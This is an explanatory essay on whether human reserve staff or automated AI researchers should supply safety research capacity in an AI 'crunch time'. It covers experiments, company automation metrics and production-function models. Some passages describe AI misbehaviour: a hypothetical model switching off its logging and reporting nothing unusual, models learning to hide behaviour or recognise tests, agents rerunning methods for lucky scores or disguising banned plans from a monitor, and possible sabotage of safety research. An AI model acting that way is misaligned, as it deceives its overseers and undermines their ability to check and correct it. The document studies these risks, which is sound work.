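# Human reserve staff or automated AI researchers as research capacity in an AI crunch time

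## What is crunch time, and who could do its research?

In writing on AI safety, crunch time is the months or few years before AI systems become too powerful for people to control or correct. By then AI already speeds up AI research a great deal, so a decade of progress might take only a year or two. Much of the most important safety work would fall in the same period. Researchers would have to work out whether new systems do what their developers intend (alignment) and how to get useful work safely out of systems that may not (control). Others would build defences against the cyberattacks and engineered diseases that powerful AI could make easier.

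Humans, AI systems or a mixture of the two could do this work. A human reserve is a group of people whom an organisation has identified in advance, and perhaps trained and vetted, and who work elsewhere until it calls them up. Surge staffing is the broader practice of adding many people to urgent work within days or weeks, whether or not they come from a reserve. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people who had been counting on grants from its foundation faced losing them, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put out an emergency call for proposals. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on its staff who had never made a grant before, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She already knew the field and the organisation well, but still found that she could not investigate any one grant in depth.

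A reserve would make more people like that available. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a pre-cleared National AI Reserve Corps. A 2026 presidential memorandum orders the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks, from design to write-up, with little human help. People often measure the work of such systems, or AI labour, in researcher-equivalents, where one unit is the output of one skilled person. The numbers discussed quickly get large. Cotra, for instance, imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers running on its computers.

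### Where the idea came from

In 2021, Eli Tyre used "final crunch time" to mean the last few months to few years before the deadline. He was adapting a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, that humanity was already in crunch time. Tyre had sometimes heard the claim that most alignment work would happen in those last years, and he asked what people should do in 2021 if it were true. He mostly suggested preparing the people who would do that work. They should study the relevant fields beforehand, practise picking up new AI tools (which might by then appear every month or faster), find out how much rest maximises their output, and learn to stay steady under frightening stakes. Other people soon dropped the word "final", and Tyre came to regret the name because the shortened phrase obscured Yudkowsky's point that the crunch had already begun. He considered "AI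 endgame" as a replacement.

In reply to Tyre, one reader suggested something close to a human reserve. The reader described people for whom alignment work is not worth doing before crunch time but who would make it their main concern once somebody declared that crunch time had come, and wanted a network ready to call on their skills. A practical problem, also raised in the replies, is that arguing over whether to activate the reserve could use up much of the time available unless people agree in advance who makes the declaration and on what evidence.

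Steven Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, uses "endgame safety" to mean the safety work left until just before, or even after, people are handling AGI algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across intellectual work generally. Byrnes thinks some endgame safety work is unavoidable, since nobody can look for bugs in an AGI's source code before the code exists. But he rejects the argument that resources should move out of today's research because researchers in the endgame will know more. They will know more, but they will also be in a severe hurry, because somebody less careful may deploy an AGI if they wait.

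Byrnes argues that hiring more people does not make up for a shortage of time, because ten times as many people rarely finish a job ten times sooner. Conceptual research, winning broad agreement for counterintuitive ideas, and building and debugging complicated tools all seem to take years. An employer who hires very fast also runs out of good candidates and ends up with people who know less and need long training. Training a reserve early is one way round the hiring problem, but reserve staff who arrive late cannot supply the missing years of research, however well trained they are. Cotra sees a version of the same limit for AI labour. When a theoretical problem needs several insights in sequence, a hundred AI systems working in parallel still have to wait for one of them to find the first.

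*Slowing AI* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman's series of posts on delaying dangerous AI, collects reasons why an hour near the end might nonetheless be worth more than an hour now. By then, stronger models help with technical safety research, and researchers have a clearer idea of what the critical systems will look like, so they can choose better problems. Governments may be trying to act. Companies can take on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a particular model safe, because the model now exists. But the field is also more crowded, and the world may be changing too fast to follow. Stein-Perlman tentatively concludes that crunch time is roughly the more valuable period, by an unclear margin that varies with the goal, and that many of its advantages depend on whether the people involved realise they are near the end.

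### What has to be true for AI labour to help

Cotra discusses how AI labour could be used in the same period. Rob Wiblin recorded his interview with her on 20 October 2025, and 80,000 Hours published it in February 2026. She was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy and has since joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in their safety plans. The idea is to use AI labour for alignment, biodefence, cyberdefence and better collective decisions instead of making AI more capable.

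Her plan depends on two conditions. First, there must be a window, lasting at least six months to a year without any drastic slowdown, in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollably powerful. Second, people must be able to notice the window as it approaches. The plan would fail if AI passed some threshold and became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, because the window would be too short and probably nobody would notice it in time.

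In Wiblin's summary of her view, the time between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence could be a year or less, which is about the minimum her condition requires. She would much prefer that society stretch the transition to ten or twenty years, in large part to make use of AI labour.

The start of crunch time is hard to notice. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, stop being informative once systems score near the maximum, and Cotra does not believe a perfect score on the tests of 2025 would have shown that a system was dangerous. She would rather track what happens inside AI companies, for example by measuring the fraction of code changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. A measured jump in how fast a company discovers new insights would also be a clear signal, though a late one. A company with a long lead might not disclose either figure.

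Even if both conditions are met, the plan could fail if AI capabilities arrive in an unlucky order. AI might become excellent at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else. People would then know that crunch time had come but have little they could use the systems for. Cotra takes this possibility seriously for philosophy, negotiation and policy design. She worries less about technical safety research, much of which closely resembles ordinary machine-learning work.

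A human reserve depends on the length of crunch time and the warning before it at least as much as AI labour does. Reservists need a signal to call them up, then enough weeks to become useful. But crunch time may not have a sharp beginning. Byrnes expects a continuum between endgame work and the rest, and Cotra says that organisations should not wait for crunch time before shifting work to AI.

### Four jobs in one piece of research

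"Doing research" covers several jobs, and AI may take them over at different times. Suppose, for example, that a company discovers that its newest model, when working alone on long programming tasks, sometimes switches off the software that logs its actions and then reports that nothing unusual happened. An automated AI researcher spends a weekend on the problem and produces a claimed fix. After retraining, the model leaves the logging software on in all 5,000 test runs, and the AI researcher concludes in its write-up that the behaviour is gone.

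Doing is everything that went into the write-up: building tasks that provoke the behaviour, preparing the training data, running the training, counting the failures.

Directing began before the weekend. Somebody chose to work on this behaviour over other problems that needed the same computing power, and somebody decided what would count as success. Success could mean that the model leaves the logs alone in tests, or that it no longer tends to hide what it does. A researcher aiming for one may miss the other entirely.

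Checking means judging whether the result is right. The 5,000 clean runs could mean that the training removed the tendency, or that it taught the model to recognise a test. Cotra had warned years earlier that models trained out of bad behaviour may learn to hide it, and Wiblin says in the interview that research has more or less confirmed this. Byrnes likewise imagines a researcher who can reproduce deceptive behaviour and applies a patch that only makes the system better at not getting caught. A good checker would want to read the training data and use tests that the model cannot tell from real work. If the AI system that produced the fix is under suspicion, the checker also needs some reason to believe the raw records.

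Deciding means authorising action on the result. The company could release the model, restrict it to internal use, or hold it back for another month of tests. Checking reduces doubt about the result but does not remove it, so whoever decides must weigh the remaining doubt against pressures such as a competitor's launch next week. This job takes authority as well as skill, so skill alone does not qualify a newcomer to do it.

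In a small research team, one person may do all four in an afternoon without noticing where one ends and the next begins. They become separate when AI takes over the doing. Cotra's measure of code that AI both writes and reviews would show doing and checking moving to AI together. She also argues that progress can become extremely fast only if AI systems take on most of the management, approval and review as well, because people can only do those things so quickly. Deference means letting AI systems make research or safety decisions without a person checking each one, and people in this debate disagree most about how much of it is tolerable.

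### The positions

One view is that the bottleneck becomes trusted people, those whose record of competence, loyalty and independence is solid enough that an organisation can safely grant them access and authority. Once AI does the research, it produces claimed fixes faster than these people can examine them, so each additional person who can tell a real fix from a cosmetic one makes a great deal of AI work usable. The organisation could have AI do the checking too, but it would then rely on systems that nobody has yet shown to be trustworthy. Cotra describes the same dilemma, in which checking everything slows the work down but giving up checking hands AI the power to take over. Trust and expertise take months or years to build, so an organisation that wants these people in crunch time has to find them beforehand.

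The opposing view is that AI labour will far exceed any human surge. A few hundred reservists would add very little to the equivalent of tens of thousands of researchers, and systems that can automate research will before long direct and check it better than someone called back from another job. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for a hypothetical AI developer called Magma, includes "human researcher obsolescence" among its possible endpoints, in which Magma automates AI development and safety work and its human technical staff can retire. On this view, the money, senior attention and time available for preparation should go to computing power and access to the best models, or to whatever AI will be worst at supplying in crunch time. Cotra, who recognises the checking problem, also provides some of the best support for this view. Over 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant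 money was paying human salaries when she spoke, and she thought that within a few years it might be right for most of it to go to AI labour. She suggests starting early on things with long lead times, such as stockpiling protective equipment and making the public familiar with the idea of a US–China treaty to slow AI down.

A middle position is that a few prepared experts matter and a large reserve does not. Only a limited number of people at a company can redirect a research programme or stop a release. It could make a real difference if those people knew the systems and had agreed beforehand what evidence would satisfy them. The five-hundredth reservist would mostly do work that AI does more cheaply, and briefing them would take up experts' time. In the case of the claimed fix for the logging problem, someone who takes this position would want two or three people who could see how little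 the 5,000 clean runs prove and had the authority to hold the model back, but would not much care whether another hundred were available to rerun the tests.

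## How much research can AI systems already do?

AI systems now do real work similar to the imaginary weekend project on the model that switched off its logging software. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct comparison with people so far. It tested AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many steps on their own, on fixing ten known faults in language models, and compared their fixes with ideas from experienced safety researchers.

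### Fixing faults that have a score

Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, try to train faults out of small open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters, with one model chosen for each fault. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting harmful answers out of a model.

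Four agents first wrote a survey of earlier methods. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the results so far, picked a method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a leaderboard that all five agents could read, and then the agent began another attempt. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

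Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so a method scores zero if even one benchmark does not improve. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. The researchers also threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

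For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, because high scores on the benchmarks the agents were trying to raise would be weak evidence. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks in all ten cases. The gains mostly held up under Petri, a tool that stages adversarial multi-turn conversations, and they also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

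For comparison, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, each had written a paper on at least one of the faults, and they could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The study team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

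Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without a chance to see a score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Because the score is a geometric mean, though, a zero may only mean that a promising idea did not improve one benchmark, which its author might have fixed in an afternoon. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas. The paper presents the comparison more carefully than the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, whose abstract does not mention that the human methods were "one-shot".

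The experiment supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods on a scale that people cannot match, and people refine what the agents find. Chen and colleagues interpret it the same way.

People had therefore done most of the directing before the agents started, by picking the faults, validating the benchmarks, choosing the models and writing the rules. Within those limits the agents seemed to need little guidance. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own starting point as in 30 extra runs where they began from a human idea. But the agents in both sets of runs had read the same survey of published research and relied heavily on it. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods were variations on one approach that builds on earlier published work. The agents were choosing among techniques for a goal that somebody else had set.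 Chen and colleagues point out that such agents have nothing to improve against if a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

AI also did much of the routine checking. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code for forbidden shortcuts before training could begin, and another monitor compared the code with the written description. A later scan of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent reran a method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

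They also ran a smaller test that looks more like crunch time, when a current model might help to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to try to fix all ten faults together in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for under three days' work, but the early version had already received some alignment-related training. The audit also covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix, so a similar score does not mean that the two models are about equally safe overall.

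*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had earlier reported a similar result. Its agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem that matters if people must one day supervise systems smarter than themselves. These agents also outperformed human researchers, and they also had a measurable score to improve, the performance of the resulting model.

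### Questions that have no score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to judge its own progress. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers by other researchers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was meant to handle.

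For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 of credit for running the model, extra computing time for experiments and free use of the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the paper as conference reviewers would.

The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed, which he called "a huge leap".

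The engineering, however, went better than predicted. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day (included in the six days), and asked for a rewrite because the drafts were so hard to read. They did not help with the research itself.

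The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. The agents then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

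Both agents had plenty of warning that something was wrong. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But the reviewer listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as roughly equal. They answered criticism of a study's basic design by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to collect better data. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient about early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

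Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software tools, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which might do better.

Both experiments used the same model, so the gap between their results probably reflects the task more than the model's general ability. Chen's agents received a score after every short training run and could drop a bad idea without wasting much work. The agents in the other study had to notice for themselves that an idea had not been tested fairly. The standards also differed, since a NeurIPS paper is harder to produce than a better score on a known fault.

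Kirgis and colleagues deliberately kept people out of the research, so their results cannot settle how much a little human direction is worth. To judge the value of a human reserve, we would also need an experiment in which a knowledgeable person checks in for ten minutes after the first five hours. That person might have saved the project by telling the agent that its dataset was too small and that it should return to its first idea, but the agent might also have made an equally bad choice the next day.

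### What the companies measure

Controlled experiments cover only a few tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing data comes from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. Only AI companies can see that work, and two of them published figures in September 2026.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached this level for 26% of the measured work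 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated, meaning it could do large parts of a task under close direction. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

"Leads" overstates Claude's role in the 26%, since a person still hands over the task and watches the work. The rise over six months is still steep, and it fits what Kirgis and colleagues found about engineering. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method that would let other companies produce comparable figures, as well as the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Consistently generous ratings would distort the 26% figure more than the rise.

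In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That figure isn't directly comparable to the equivalent of 100,000 able researchers in Cotra's imagined company, because one person's project may use dozens of agents, some of them waiting for tests to finish or repeating each other's work.

AI has sped up research overall much less than the number of agents might suggest. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is partly because other steps slow the work, including human code review at Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports.

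OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June 2026, agents had run for fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation had worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 worth of agent services a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

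AI agents still often need human help to succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how agents did on tasks that researchers gave them, leaving out those where the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to intervene at least once. The figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of intervention. Correcting a file path and rescuing a confused experiment would both count, though the first takes no research skill and the second may take a lot. A company planning its staffing for crunch time would want to know how often the help had to come from an expert.

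The agents' share of the work also varies by job. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. Several teams that ran help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements to its systems. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output. That may be partly because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code to run it. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

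All these numbers are self-reported by companies. On 5 November, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove confidential information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning behind them. Much of the removed material also had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports significant uncertainty among both its own researchers and Anthropic's. Outsiders who hope to use such figures to decide when to call up a reserve should therefore expect an ambiguous signal.

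### Will safety research be slower to automate?

Cotra's worry about an unlucky order also applies within AI research. If AI speeds up capabilities research (the work of making AI more powerful) a year or two before it speeds up safety research, people will have to do more of the safety work, and those who have prepared will be more valuable.

The main reason to expect this order is that progress in capabilities research is easier to check. Somebody trying to make training cheaper can measure the cost after every change, while somebody working on the theory of alignment often cannot tell whether an idea is progress. Capabilities research also tends to involve more engineering, which agents are already good at, and it offers AI systems more published work and code to learn from. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to automate it. And if a system has aims that it hides from its developers,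 it might sabotage research that could expose those aims while willingly helping with research that makes AI more powerful.

However, there are reasons to expect extra researchers, human or artificial, to help safety research more than pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Much of the work on pre-training depends on a few enormous experiments, which limits what extra researchers can add, whereas many safety projects need little computing power. Safety research can also make use of large amounts of crude work. For example, someone testing a monitor meant to catch sabotage benefits from thousands of examples of attempted sabotage, even if most of them are crude, but a thousand mediocre ideas for pre-training are not much help.

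Longer tasks could slow both capabilities and alignment research, and it is not obvious which they would slow more. As models become able to work for weeks without help, measuring whether a change has made them more capable could take weeks too. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in alignment. The faults in their study show up in short tests, but worse ones may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, since feedback on capability is easier to obtain.

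Safety and capabilities research both include work that is easy for AI to speed up and work that is hard. In safety, tests for dangerous abilities and work on AI control involve a lot of engineering and will probably speed up early, while alignment theory will probably be among the last areas to speed up. In capabilities research, making training more efficient and building tools for agents also seem likely to speed up early.

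The evidence fits this divide between safety research that can be tested and safety research that can't. The agents could reduce measured deception in a small model because people had already built several tests for it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider tasks where no such test exists and human judgment is unreliable. They expect AI-generated research on these tasks to contain systematic, undetected errors, partly because a system trained to satisfy reviewers will keep the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. These errors may also be unlike human ones, and agents with the same training may all make them. A company could then believe it had automated this research when its agents were only producing convincing papers.

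There is very little direct evidence on whether AI will speed up capabilities or safety research first. Chan and colleagues list whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety among the questions that existing data may not answer. Mint reports figures from Anthropic that offer a small clue. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. By that measure, safety used more AI relative to its size. Anthropic regards the figures as conservative, but computing power is an uneven measure of effort because some safety research depends mostly on human expertise. A single week at one company also cannot show which field will speed up first.

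AI is likely to speed up capabilities research more than safety research at first. Safety research with good benchmarks may keep up, but conceptual and hard-to-check work will probably lag. In that case, reserve staff who can run standard experiments would duplicate what agents already do cheaply. People who can turn a vague worry into a good test would be more useful, because each new test gives the agents something to work on.

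### The four jobs in late 2026

The table groups the results into doing, directing, checking and deciding. "Alone" means that people set the task and its rules beforehand but did not steer the work while it was going on.

| Job | What AI does alone | What AI does with help | What AI has not been shown to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Reviews literature, writes code, runs experiments and drafts papers (Kirgis and colleagues); finds training methods that raise a fixed score (Chen and colleagues) | Completes many tasks of four to eight hours, with a person intervening in over half of the successes (OpenAI) | Answer an open research question to the standard of a top conference (Kirgis and colleagues) |
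| Directing | Chooses which technique to try next towards a goal that people have set (Chen and colleagues) | Carries a general instruction through most of a task while a person supervises (Mint) | Choose which problems matter and what would count as solving them |
| Checking | Reads code for forbidden shortcuts and compares it with its description (Chen and colleagues) | Finds many of the faults that experts find in a paper, but needs someone to say which are fatal (Kirgis and colleagues) | Reliably judge research that has no agreed test |
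| Deciding | Approves or rejects the code for a small training run under written rules (Chen and colleagues) | None of these studies tested this | Take responsibility for scaling, pausing or deploying a system, which people still decide at OpenAI |

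## How does plentiful AI labour change the value of one more person?

A person who joins a safety team in crunch time could add almost nothing to what AI already produces, or could make a great deal of AI work usable, depending on how human and AI work combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) contrasts two possibilities in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*.

In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI does more, and only the sum matters. Oldenziel thinks this model underlies the common remark that most safety work done today is marginal because most of the work will happen in crunch time.

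In the multiplicative model, people become "research managers" for AI systems that work like graduate students, and the scarce input is people's ability to direct the work and judge the results. People who understand the subject better get more out of the AI. Oldenziel suggests that research experience gained now could be worth ten times as much in crunch time, but he offers the number as an illustration and gives no calculation for it.

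### Three models with the same numbers

Suppose a company has 500 people it trusts to direct and check research and, like the company Cotra imagines, AI labour worth 100,000 researchers. Let H be the number of people, A the AI labour and R the research output, with A and R measured in researcher-equivalents. The table shows how much R grows if the company doubles one input and keeps the other fixed.

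| Model | Formula | Doubling the people adds | Doubling the AI labour adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | R = H + A | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Multiplicative, a = 0.3 | R = H^a × A^(1−a) | 23% | 62% |
| Bottleneck, k = 50 | R = min(A, kH) | 100% | 0% |
| Bottleneck, k = 200 | R = min(A, kH) | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the number of people raises the additive total from 100,500 to 101,000, an increase of only about 0.5%. In the multiplicative model, it multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, however many people and AIs the company starts with.

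The bottleneck model is a stricter version of Oldenziel's second idea because it assumes that AI work has no value unless someone directs and checks it. The supervision span, k, is the number of researcher-equivalents that one person can direct and check. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities. With a span of 50, the 500 people can handle 25,000 researcher-equivalents, and the other 75,000 are wasted. Another 500 people would double the usable amount. With a span of 200, the original 500 can already handle everything, so new people would have nothing to supervise. Losing 100 people would still cut output by a fifth, so the company would want a few replacements on call but no expansion.

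All of these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured the span k for AI-assisted safety research. In an eight-hour day, a span of 50 leaves a person just under ten minutes for each researcher-day of AI work, and a span of 200 leaves less than two and a half minutes.

There is slightly more evidence for the value of a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that when a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, which is the percentage change in output that follows a 1% change in that input. For people, this elasticity is a. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training leading models went on researchers' salaries, so 0.3 would have been a reasonable guess for a in the recent past. But most of the remaining money bought computing power for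 training and experiments, so we can learn little from the estimate about how people combine with AI researchers.

Tenfold growth would bring AI labour to a million researcher-equivalents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has described a company on this scale, with the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers each working 50 times as fast as a person.

In the additive model, one more person still adds one researcher's worth of work, but that is now a tenth as large a share of the total. In the multiplicative model, the same person adds about five times as much research as before. The value of one more person changes most in the bottleneck model with a span of 200. The 500 people can now handle only a tenth of the AI labour, so a newcomer who would have added nothing before the growth now adds 200 researcher-equivalents. For the original 500 to handle all of it, each would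 need a span of 2,000, which leaves about 14 seconds of their time for each researcher-day of AI work.

Plentiful AI labour therefore makes a person more valuable only if people supply something that AI can't. In the bottleneck model, the value of adding another person falls to zero once the company has A/k people. With 100,000 researcher-equivalents and a span (k) of 50, the company can use 2,000 people, which is 1,500 more than it has. If the span is 150, it has room for only about 170 more. A planner who underestimates k by a factor of three could therefore prepare a reserve nine times too big.

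### One formula for all three

Economists usually treat these models as cases of a single formula:

R = [a(kH)^ρ + (1 − a)A^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI labour and people can replace each other. If people become 1% more expensive relative to AI labour, a company producing the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of AI labour to people by σ%.

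When σ is very large, ρ approaches 1 and the formula becomes a weighted sum. With equal weights and k set to 1, that sum is half of H + A, so it gives the same percentages as the additive model. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the multiplicative model, apart from a constant. When σ approaches 0, output approaches the smaller of kH and A, which is the bottleneck model. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other, whereas if σ is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of people.

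In this formula k and H appear only as a product, kH, so doubling the supervision span has the same effect as doubling the number of people, at every value of σ. In the example with a span of 50, the company could reach 50,000 researcher-equivalents by finding 500 more trusted people or by giving the 500 it has tools that double their span. If it did both, it would reach 100,000, where the AI labour itself would become the limit.

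### More people or better oversight?

Somebody replied to Oldenziel with roughly this alternative. Suppose you want AI systems to solve some problem in early crunch time, and you expect your ability to supervise them to be the bottleneck. You could spend 2025 researching the problem, so that you could later supervise them as an academic supervises graduate students. Or you could work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not assess unaided. Examples in the reply include monitoring a model's written reasoning or internal activity, formal verification, and having AI systems debate each other.

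The replier expected oversight research to help more, even with the original problem, partly because its benefits would spread to everyone else's problems and partly because the shortage of graduate supervisors would not last long. A more persistent obstacle would be oversight too weak for a company to use its strongest models safely. Better oversight would then raise k in the formula, and it would also raise A, because the company could put more capable systems to work.

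Oldenziel doubted that the second option existed. The replier had promised more powerful models "for the same chance of catastrophe", and Oldenziel objected that nobody can measure that chance. Expert estimates of the probability of doom range from almost 0 to 99%. He thought a serious estimate would require the same fundamental scientific progress that the replier wanted to put second. The replier answered that the relevant probability is the narrower one that a particular model, already tested, causes a particular catastrophe under a particular plan, and expected experts to disagree much less about it. If even that was too hard to quantify, the replier suggested, a company could ask whether its safety team was equally worried about two plans. Oldenziel was not persuaded that being more specific helped.

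This disagreement matters for k because a span is only meaningful at a given standard of checking. One person could nominally supervise 10,000 AI researchers by approving everything they send. If a new monitoring tool lets each person handle twice as much work, the company needs an independent way to tell whether the tool catches problems or just makes people comfortable checking less. The company could plant known errors like the faults in the study by Chen and colleagues and count how many get through, but nobody may know what errors to plant for the conceptual questions that concern Oldenziel. The replier's case for tools over expertise is therefore strongest where results are easy to test.

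Expertise may also affect k more than a headcount suggests. Another commenter in the thread could get value from language models only on subjects they almost understood already. The models usually gave a series of convincing wrong answers first, and the commenter could spot these quickly only on such subjects. They called the models a "competence multiplier" and added that some competence values are negative. Someone who approves a bad result can leave a project worse off than if nobody had checked it, so H should count only people who can tell good work from bad. Newcomers might well have a smaller span than the staff they join.

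### When the research waits for a person

The models so far describe how much research gets done. In crunch time, an organisation may care more about how soon a particular piece of research is finished.

Suppose a job would take a person 100 days. AI can do 90 days of that work 100 times faster, but people still have to do the other 10 days' work, and the two parts can't overlap. The job now takes 10 days for the human part and 0.9 days for the AI part, so it is only about 9 times faster overall. Doubling the AI's speed would save less than half a day more, because the human part would still take 10 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

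If two people can split the human part evenly, it takes 5 days and the whole job takes 5.9, about 17 times faster than the original. For this job, adding a second person saves far more time than speeding up the AI any further could.

But another person helps only if the human part of the work can be divided. Two people can each read half of a set of training data, but they can't usefully split a decision about which experiment to run next. They also may not be able to make two decisions at the same time, because the second may depend on how the first turned out. Splitting work also takes time, because the newcomer has to learn what the first person already knows.

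Extra people can still increase the number of jobs a company finishes, even when people can't share the work on each job. If 50 people each take one such job and finish in 10.9 days, 50 more people could finish another 50 jobs in the same time. The newcomers could help finish the original 50 sooner, in 5.9 days, only if the human part of each job could be shared. A reserve is therefore better suited to a crunch with many separate problems than to one with a single urgent problem that a few people already understand.

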